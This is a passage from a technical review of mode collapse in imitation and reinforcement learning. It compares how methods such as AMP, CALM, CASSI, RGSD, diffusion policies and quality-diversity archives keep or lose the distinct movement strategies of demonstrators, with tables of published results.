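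The low score of 20 out of 160 is hard to interpret because the highest attainable score is unknown. The classifier may confuse similar clips, and the paper gives no score for the recordings themselves. The test also uses random codes, whereas CALM trains only with codes from clips. The 78% may be better evidence of coverage, since a policy that had lost most of the movements would be very unlikely to pass so often, though people may have accepted one walk as a copy of another.

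Tessler and colleagues write that mode collapse "remains an open challenge". Their example is a character that receives the code for standing idle but makes tiny movements and slowly drifts. This is closer to copying a behavior imprecisely than to losing it.

### Clips are not demonstrators

A policy can cover many clips without preserving the differences between the actors who performed them. AMP's 56 walking and running clips came from eight actors. If each actor had supplied seven, a policy that copied all seven clips of one actor would cover 12.5% of the collection, and a policy that copied one clip from each actor would cover 14%. Their coverage is nearly equal, but the first policy has lost seven of the eight actors. None of the tests of AMP, ASE or CALM checked whether the policy kept each actor's way of moving.

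Animation and driving simulation also have conflicting aims. Animators want characters to switch smoothly between any two movements, so ASE and CALM change the code during training runs. AMP's character learned to walk up to a target and punch it from clips that each showed only walking or only punching. Peng and colleagues rightly count this as a success, but in a driving simulator, combining pieces from different drivers in one run would be mode mixing.

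Two seconds of movement can also be too short to reveal a strategy. In the two-obstacle example, a code for a two-second piece could record which side the driver took at one obstacle, but not that the driver took the same side at the next.

### Robots that repeat part of a movement

Collapse can happen even with a single movement. In *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations*, Li, Vlastelica and colleagues (2022) describe a policy that repeats only the part of a movement that earns a high reward. For example, a robot learning a backflip might crouch and straighten repeatedly, because both transitions occur in the demonstration.

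Their method, WASABI, replaces AMP's least-squares loss with a Wasserstein loss, as InfoGAIL did with GAIL's loss, so that even a policy far from the demonstration gets some guidance. It can also give the discriminator a longer window of successive states. If the window includes both the crouch and the take-off, the discriminator can detect a robot that never leaves the ground.

For the rough demonstrations, a person carried Solo 8, a small four-legged robot, through each movement by hand, and the researchers recorded the motion of its body but not its legs. The table gives the distance between the simulated robot's movement and the demonstration after aligning the two in time, so lower is better. Windows are measured in time steps of 0.02 seconds.

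| Movement | Wasserstein: distance (window) | Least squares: distance (window) | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | 132 (2) | 155 (2) | 216 |
| Wave | 247 (4) | 231 (4) | 460 |
| Stand on hind legs | 351 (4) | 678 (2) | 494 |
| Backflip | 477 (16) | 814 (2) | 878 |

Only the Wasserstein version learned the two hardest movements, but it also had longer windows on both, because the researchers tuned each method separately. A test with simulated demonstrations helps separate the effect of the loss from that of window length. The Wasserstein version did better on both movements with windows of 2 steps than the least-squares version did with windows of 8. On the backflip, it earned a task reward of 0.36, compared with 0.12 for the least-squares version.

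The evidence for longer windows is weaker. They tended to speed up learning and slightly improve the result with simulated demonstrations, but with hand-held ones Li and colleagues found no clear benefit, and longer windows sometimes made the robot fail. Li and colleagues didn't measure how often policies repeated part of a movement, so better scores are only indirect evidence that the remedies prevented collapse. The leap, the wave and the backflip all worked on the real robot.

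### Six gaits from unlabelled data

*Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (Li, Blaes and colleagues, 2022), from the same laboratory, comes closest of these studies to recovering demonstrators' strategies. Li, Blaes and colleagues took six policies that each moved Solo 8 in a different way: crawl, walk, trot, leap, wave and stilt. They recorded 1,000 runs from each policy, cut the runs into eight-step pieces, and mixed the pieces without labels.

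CASSI adds a reward like InfoGAIL's to AMP. The network that guesses the code receives several successive states instead of a single pair. CASSI trains several such networks and gives the policy a bonus where they disagree. Without this bonus, the policy would have little incentive to try unfamiliar movements, because the networks haven't yet learned to recognise them.

With six codes, each code came to produce a different one of the six gaits. AMP alone produced a single pattern of movement whatever the code. To check this, Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the true labels and calculated two scores from its predictions:

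- *Diversity* is the entropy of the predictions averaged over all codes, which is at most log 6 = 1.79.
- *Fidelity* is minus the average entropy of the predictions for each code, which is at most 0.

The two add up to the mutual information between the codes and the true gaits. A policy that lost one gait and repeated another would score at most 1.56.

CASSI's code-guessing network also sorted the experts' recordings, with an error of 0.016% in its best result, which used pieces of eight steps. A standard clustering method had an error of 70.2% on the same pieces, which fell to 0.08% only with whole runs of 120 steps.

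These results are much better than InfoGAIL's in most later comparisons, but the conditions were favourable. Every gait had the same amount of data, the number of codes was right, and the gaits were easy to tell apart. The researchers also chose which features the code-guessing network received, and note that this choice determines which differences count as separate skills. Including the joints, for example, helps the network distinguish gaits that move the body in the same way.

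When the number of codes was not six, some codes produced blends of several gaits. This test also rewarded the robot for matching a target speed. The blends did that well, so the researchers called them "novel" and "useful", but they would be errors for someone trying to recover the six original gaits.

The researchers recorded ten runs for each code on the real Solo 8, and the same classifier still recognised the gaits. The robot could also change gait when they changed the code during a run.

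### Clips as a source of labels

The 2025 review by Li and colleagues describes several groups of remedies for mode collapse in this field. CASSI, ASE and CALM learn their latent codes without labels. Others, such as Multi-AMP and CASE, use a label for each class of movement, which prevents the policy from losing a whole class, although it can still lose variety within one. PHC learns separate movement skills one after another and trains another policy to combine them.

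Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, note, as Eysenbach and colleagues had, that mutual information can reward trivial differences between skills. Their method, RGSD, trains the encoder on the recordings before the policy starts to learn. States from the same clip get nearly the same code, and states from different clips get codes that are far apart. The encoder then stays fixed while the policy learns to imitate, and the policy's reward has the same form as ASE's mutual-information reward:

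κ·μ(s)·z + constant

This reward is high in ASE when the encoder can distinguish the policy's behaviours from one another, whereas in RGSD it is high when the policy's states resemble those of the clip that the code came from. RGSD uses the clip that each frame came from as its label, so it works without manual labelling, and it needs no discriminator.

RGSD trains partly on codes from clips and partly on random codes. To test why this matters, Rho and colleagues gave trained policies codes close to a clip's own code. They used 20 clips and scored each policy by the Fréchet distance between features of its movements and those of the originals, where lower is better. For walking, CALM's score worsened from 1.4 to 15.5, and for running it went from 13.9 to 26.7, while RGSD's stayed fairly stable. The researchers attribute the difference to CALM training only on the codes of actual clips.

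In another test, the character had to reach a goal, either in any style or while sidestepping or walking backwards. When any style was allowed, the character trained with ASE often stood still and failed to reach the goal. When the researchers requested a style, the CALM character eventually dropped it and ran forwards. Only the RGSD character kept to the requested style consistently, even when that required a long detour. But the researchers had removed what they call engineering techniques from ASE and CALM to compare the basic algorithms, so the original systems might have done better.

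RGSD is also designed to produce movements that aren't in the recordings. From a single clip of sidestepping to the right, it learned to sidestep in many directions. This is useful for an animated character but would be a fault in a model of how one particular person moves.

The 2025 review also describes a return to *tracking*, in which the policy receives a reference movement and earns a reward for matching it frame by frame. Tessler and colleagues point out that the error on each clip shows how well the policy performs it, so a program can give more practice to the clips with high error. But a policy trained to follow a recording closely has little freedom to depart from it when a task requires a different movement.

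## Is adversarial training the cause? Evidence from other ways of keeping several strategies (2023 to 2026)

Reinforcement learning with an ordinary task reward can make a policy lose strategies it had already learned, and in some recent tests so did behaviour cloning, which uses no reward. Neither method has a discriminator, so GAIL itself is not the whole explanation for mode collapse. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis blame GAIL because, they say, it assumes that all demonstrations come from a single mode of behaviour.

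### How a cloned policy can keep several strategies

Diffusion policies, which date from 2023, learn by cloning. During training, the program adds random noise to a recorded action or a short sequence of actions, and the network learns to recover the original from the noisy version and the state. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps. Different starting noise can lead to different actions, so in the same state the policy can pass on the left in one run and on the right in another.

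The network minimises squared error, the same loss that makes simpler cloned policies steer at the obstacle, but its input includes the noisy action, which is evidence of which side the driver chose. If half the drivers steer at −1 and half at +1, and the noisy value is 0.5, the best guess at the original action is tanh(0.5/σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. When σ is 2, the guess is 0.12, close to the average. When σ is 0.5, it is 0.96. The policy therefore starts near the middle and moves to one side as the noise shrinks.

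*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* tested several kinds of policy on four navigation tasks with known routes. Each task had 1,000 demonstrations, and the policy had to predict a whole 60-point path from one picture. The table gives the success rate, then the share of routes that at least one successful run followed, both averaged over three seeds. Flow matching is another way of turning noise into actions step by step.

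| Policy | 2 routes | 4 routes | 16 corridors | 16 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| VAE, continuous code | 96% / 100% | 94% / 100% | 47% / 94% | 48% / 100% |
| VAE, discrete code | 57% / 60% | 67% / 67% | 52% / 94% | 52% / 99% |
| Diffusion | 100% / 100% | 89% / 100% | 41% / 95% | 44% / 97% |
| Flow matching | 94% / 100% | 91% / 100% | 44% / 98% | 49% / 99% |

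Apart from the discrete-code VAE, every policy that could represent several routes kept nearly all of them, without any practice in a simulator.

The discrete-code policy did well on the hard tasks but failed in some runs on the easy ones. Its scores for four routes are consistent with two runs succeeding and one failing completely. The researchers suspect that learning the codes and the policy in a single stage made training unstable. Hsiao and colleagues' categorical code had clearly beaten a Gaussian one, so discrete codes are not always a weakness. The scores can't show whether the failed runs dropped routes or averaged them, because a route counts only if a run completes it.

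On the tasks with 16 routes, about half the runs failed even though the policies covered almost every route. A small change in the starting noise usually produces a small change in the path, so some noise leads to paths between two valid routes, even when the policy has kept both. When the researchers moved gradually from the noise for one route to the noise for another in the flow-matching policy, about half of the intermediate points gave invalid paths on the two hard tasks, and almost none did on the easy ones.

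Success on standard robot benchmarks is much weaker evidence that a policy has kept several modes. The same researchers estimated that the demonstrations for five widely used simulated benchmarks contain between 1.0 and 1.2 distinct choices in a typical state. They also built a real task in which a surgical robot could grasp tissue safely on either side of a sensitive area. The deterministic policy never succeeded, but one policy that had collapsed to a single side succeeded 85% of the time.

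### Diffusion policies that dropped a strategy anyway

In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found severe mode dropping in diffusion policies trained only by cloning. In their main task, Push-T, a robot has to turn a T-shaped block by 180 degrees, and both directions work equally well. Each training batch paired every demonstration with its mirror image, so neither direction was more common. Across ten seeds, each policy still turned the block in its preferred direction in 97.6% of runs on average, and that direction varied from seed to seed. Eight of the ten policies never used the other direction in 50 runs.

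To test whether diffusion itself was the cause, the researchers calculated the ideal noise-removal function directly from the recorded actions. With the same number of steps, this function produced both directions about equally often. The trained network had not learned it. At the noise level where the two directions should separate, moving the input from one direction's actions towards the other's changed the network's output only 5.6% as much as it changed the ideal output.

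Zhang and colleagues blame mode collapse on the random pairing of actions with noise during training. When two strategies involve similar actions, their noisy versions overlap, and the network has to learn a sharp distinction from limited data. If the distinction it learns is too weak, a small accidental bias can send nearly all the noise to one strategy. Their remedy, which needs no labels, matches the actions in each batch to the noise samples closest to them.

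| Task | Most common strategy, random pairing | Most common strategy, matched noise | Task score, random / matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 97.6% | 65.0% | 95.2% / 95.4% |
| Stack blocks | 96.7% | 80.0% | 96.7% / 96.7% |
| Place bread | 95.6% | 66.7% | 100% / 97.8% |
| Humanoid, fruit to plate | 100% | 50% | 75% / 60% |
| Humanoid, can to bin | 100% | 50% | 100% / 90% |

The humanoid results come from one training run per task on a real robot, so they are less certain. On two further tasks with four strategies each, the ordinary policy used only three. Matching brought back the missing strategy both times, but in one task it succeeded in only 40% of attempts.

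These results seem to conflict with the good coverage on the navigation tasks. The difference may arise because every navigation example involved a choice between routes, whereas in many states of a Push-T recording the block is already turning one way. This leaves the network few examples of the choice to learn from. The Push-T policy also chooses new actions repeatedly during a run, which can amplify a small preference. Neither team tested these explanations against each other. Still, Zhang and colleagues show that a policy can fail to reproduce half of the behavior in a balanced data set even without a discriminator or reinforcement learning.

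### What further reinforcement learning does

Cloned policies often make mistakes, so researchers improve them with reinforcement learning. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* measured how this affects the policies' strategies. It compared three ways of improving a diffusion policy: adding a learned correction to its actions, choosing its starting noise, and updating its weights.

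The paper's remedy adds a latent code and a reward much like InfoGAIL's. One network outputs the noise based on the state and the code, and another predicts the code from the states the robot reaches. At first, the only reward is for correct predictions, so that the codes produce different behaviour before the task reward can favour one strategy. If the cloned policy stays frozen, the codes can only select behaviour that it can already produce. This ties them to the demonstrations more closely than InfoGAIL's codes are, though two codes could still each cover part of the same strategy.

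The table gives the entropy of the strategies used, scaled so that 1 means all strategies are used equally often. Where an entry has two figures, the second is for training with the mutual-information reward.

| Task | After cloning | Correction to actions | Choice of noise | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, 2 strategies | 0.99 | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.66 → 0.67 |
| Lift, 2 | 0.97 | 0.00 → 1.00 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.05 → 0.06 |
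| Avoid obstacles, 24 | 0.63 | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.01 → 0.58 | 0.13 → 0.57 |
| Four-legged robot, 4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.00 → 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Kitchen, 24 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0.08 |

Collapse was common, but most policies kept both strategies in Reach. The researchers think shorter routes had an advantage in the obstacle task. There, the cloned policy could complete 20 of the 24 routes at least 80% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to between 1 and 6 routes, and fine-tuning with the mutual-information reward reduced it to between 7 and 10. The reward also failed in Lift when fine-tuning updated the policy's weights.

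On the four-legged robot, the researchers replaced the mutual-information reward with either an entropy bonus or a bonus for unfamiliar states. In both cases, the noise-choosing policy still ended up with a single strategy. This fits the earlier point that randomness in individual actions doesn't preserve a choice between whole runs.

Simsir and Oguz (2026), in *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, tried limiting how far the policy could move from the cloned one. Their method adds a learned shift to the starting noise and penalises it when its average squared size exceeds a limit δ. They tested it on a plane with four equally rewarding goals, all of which the cloned policy reached. The improved policy still reached several goals with δ at 0.01 or 0.05, but settled on one with δ at 0.1.

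A rough calculation shows why such small limits matter. Simsir and Oguz approximate the KL divergence between the shifted and original noise as half the squared size of the shift, which adds up to at most 10δ over the 20 steps of a run. The divergence between the goals reached before and after steering can't exceed that total, which limits how often a policy that began with an even split can choose one goal.

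| δ | Total KL allowed, in nats | Largest possible share for one goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 46% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 91% |

The limits are approximate, because the penalty doesn't enforce δ exactly and the KL formula assumes that the shift varies slowly with the noise. But they match the pattern in the paper's plots. In a longer obstacle course, the policy again kept several routes when δ was 0.01 or 0.05 but concentrated on a narrow one when it was 0.3. Simsir and Oguz set δ to 0.35 for most of their other benchmarks, and this improved performance.

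GAIL is usually trained with TRPO or PPO, which limit the size of each update but not the total distance from the starting policy, so many small updates can still remove a strategy.

### Is maximising reward enough to cause collapse?

Sinha and colleagues argue that maximising expected reward leads to collapse, even with perfect exploration. In their idealised model with fixed rewards, the policy's score for each outcome rises at the rate pᵢaᵢ, the outcome's probability times its advantage.

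In the earlier example, equally good left and right passes start at 40% and 30%, and the left's lead grows as long as the car sometimes crashes. Under this idealised training, crashes become rarer but never stop completely, so the lead keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Solving the equations gives the following shares.

| Crashes | Left passes | Right passes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 30% |
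| 10% | 55% | 35% |
| 1% | 71% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 85% | 15% |
| 0.01% | 94% | 6% |

A small early lead eventually becomes near-total, which makes the argument stronger than it first appears. But each tenfold fall in crashes takes about ten times as long as the one before, so practical training would probably stop before the lead got that large, unless sampling noise removed the passes on the right sooner.

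GAIL doesn't meet the condition that rewards are fixed. The next table gives the rate pᵢaᵢ for each side at the start of the example, when half the experts pass on each side and none crash. The out-of-date discriminator was ideal when the car passed on each side 20% of the time.

| Reward | Left | Right | Side that gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 1 for any safe pass | 0.120 | 0.090 | Left |
| GAIL, ideal discriminator | 0.077 | 0.109 | Right |
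| GAIL, out-of-date discriminator | 0.150 | 0.113 | Left |

The argument doesn't prove that GAIL must collapse, because an ideal discriminator reverses the drift, though the drift can return if the discriminator is out of date. No experiment in these papers trains the same cloned policy on a task reward in one run and on a discriminator's reward in another. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether adversarial training makes collapse more or less likely.

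Sinha and colleagues also go too far when they call collapse inevitable regardless of entropy bonuses. A penalty on the KL divergence from a reference policy changes the objective and can change its solution. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that, with fixed rewards V(a) and a penalty of weight τ, the best policy is

π\*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(V(a)/τ) / Z

where π₀ is the reference policy and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. If left and right earn the same reward, this policy keeps them in their original proportions. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, but it guarantees only that no action has a probability of exactly zero. If left earns 0.1 more than right and τ is 0.02, an even split becomes 148 to 1.

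Training may also miss the best policy. In another test by Sinha and colleagues, 35 paths led to one outcome and 7 led to another with the same reward. An entropy bonus that favoured all the paths equally would send 83% of the runs to the first outcome, but standard training with an entropy bonus sent nearly 100% there.

The proposed remedy, dividing an outcome's reward by its estimated probability, kept both outcomes at similar frequencies. If the reward for an outcome is proportional to how often experts choose it, this correction produces the ratio u = p/q, the same reward that minimises forward KL. It also has the same weakness, since it can't reward outcomes missing from the batch. When a language model had to propose causal graphs to fit some data, the correction recovered 44% of the valid graphs with 16 samples per group but only 18% with four. Standard training recovered 16%.

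### Rewarding coverage instead of imitation

Quality-diversity methods store many policies separately instead of relying on one policy that can overwrite its own strategies. The user chooses a few measures of behaviour, such as the share of time each foot touches the ground, and divides their possible values into cells. An archive keeps the best policy found for each cell.

Wan, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Diversifying Policy Behaviors with Extrinsic Behavioral Curiosity*, combined this approach with GAIL. They added a bonus to GAIL's reward at every step of a run that landed in a cell for which the archive had no policy yet. With four demonstrations per task, the archive covered nearly all the cells for a cheetah, a walker and a humanoid. The sum of the scores in the archive was 30% to 185% higher than with GAIL without the bonus.

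The bonus worked less well on an ant with four foot-contact measures, where coverage rose only from 76% to 77% and the total score remained negative. The researchers also used the true task reward, which an imitation learner would not normally have, to decide which policies to store.

Yu, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Imitation from Diverse Behaviors*, take a similar approach but add the bonus one step at a time. To stop the policy from overfitting to the few behaviours in the demonstrations, they also give the reward function the behaviour measure, much as a conditional discriminator receives a code.

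A method for recovering the demonstrators' strategies is meant to stay close to the behaviours they demonstrated. Four demonstrations can occupy at most four cells, so if an archive fills many more, most of its policies behave in ways that no demonstrator did. Those extra policies are useful for a robot with a damaged leg, which may need an unusual gait. In a traffic simulator, they could fill the road with cars that pass at every possible distance and speed, including those that real drivers rarely choose.

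An archive with full coverage can also lose a real strategy. If the measures record only foot contact, two walks with the same rhythm but different arm swings fall in the same cell, and the archive keeps only the higher-scoring one. Wan and colleagues found that using two different demonstrations on the humanoid raised the total score by about 15%. But this score measures how well the archived policies move across all the cells, not whether the archive still contains either demonstrator's way of walking.
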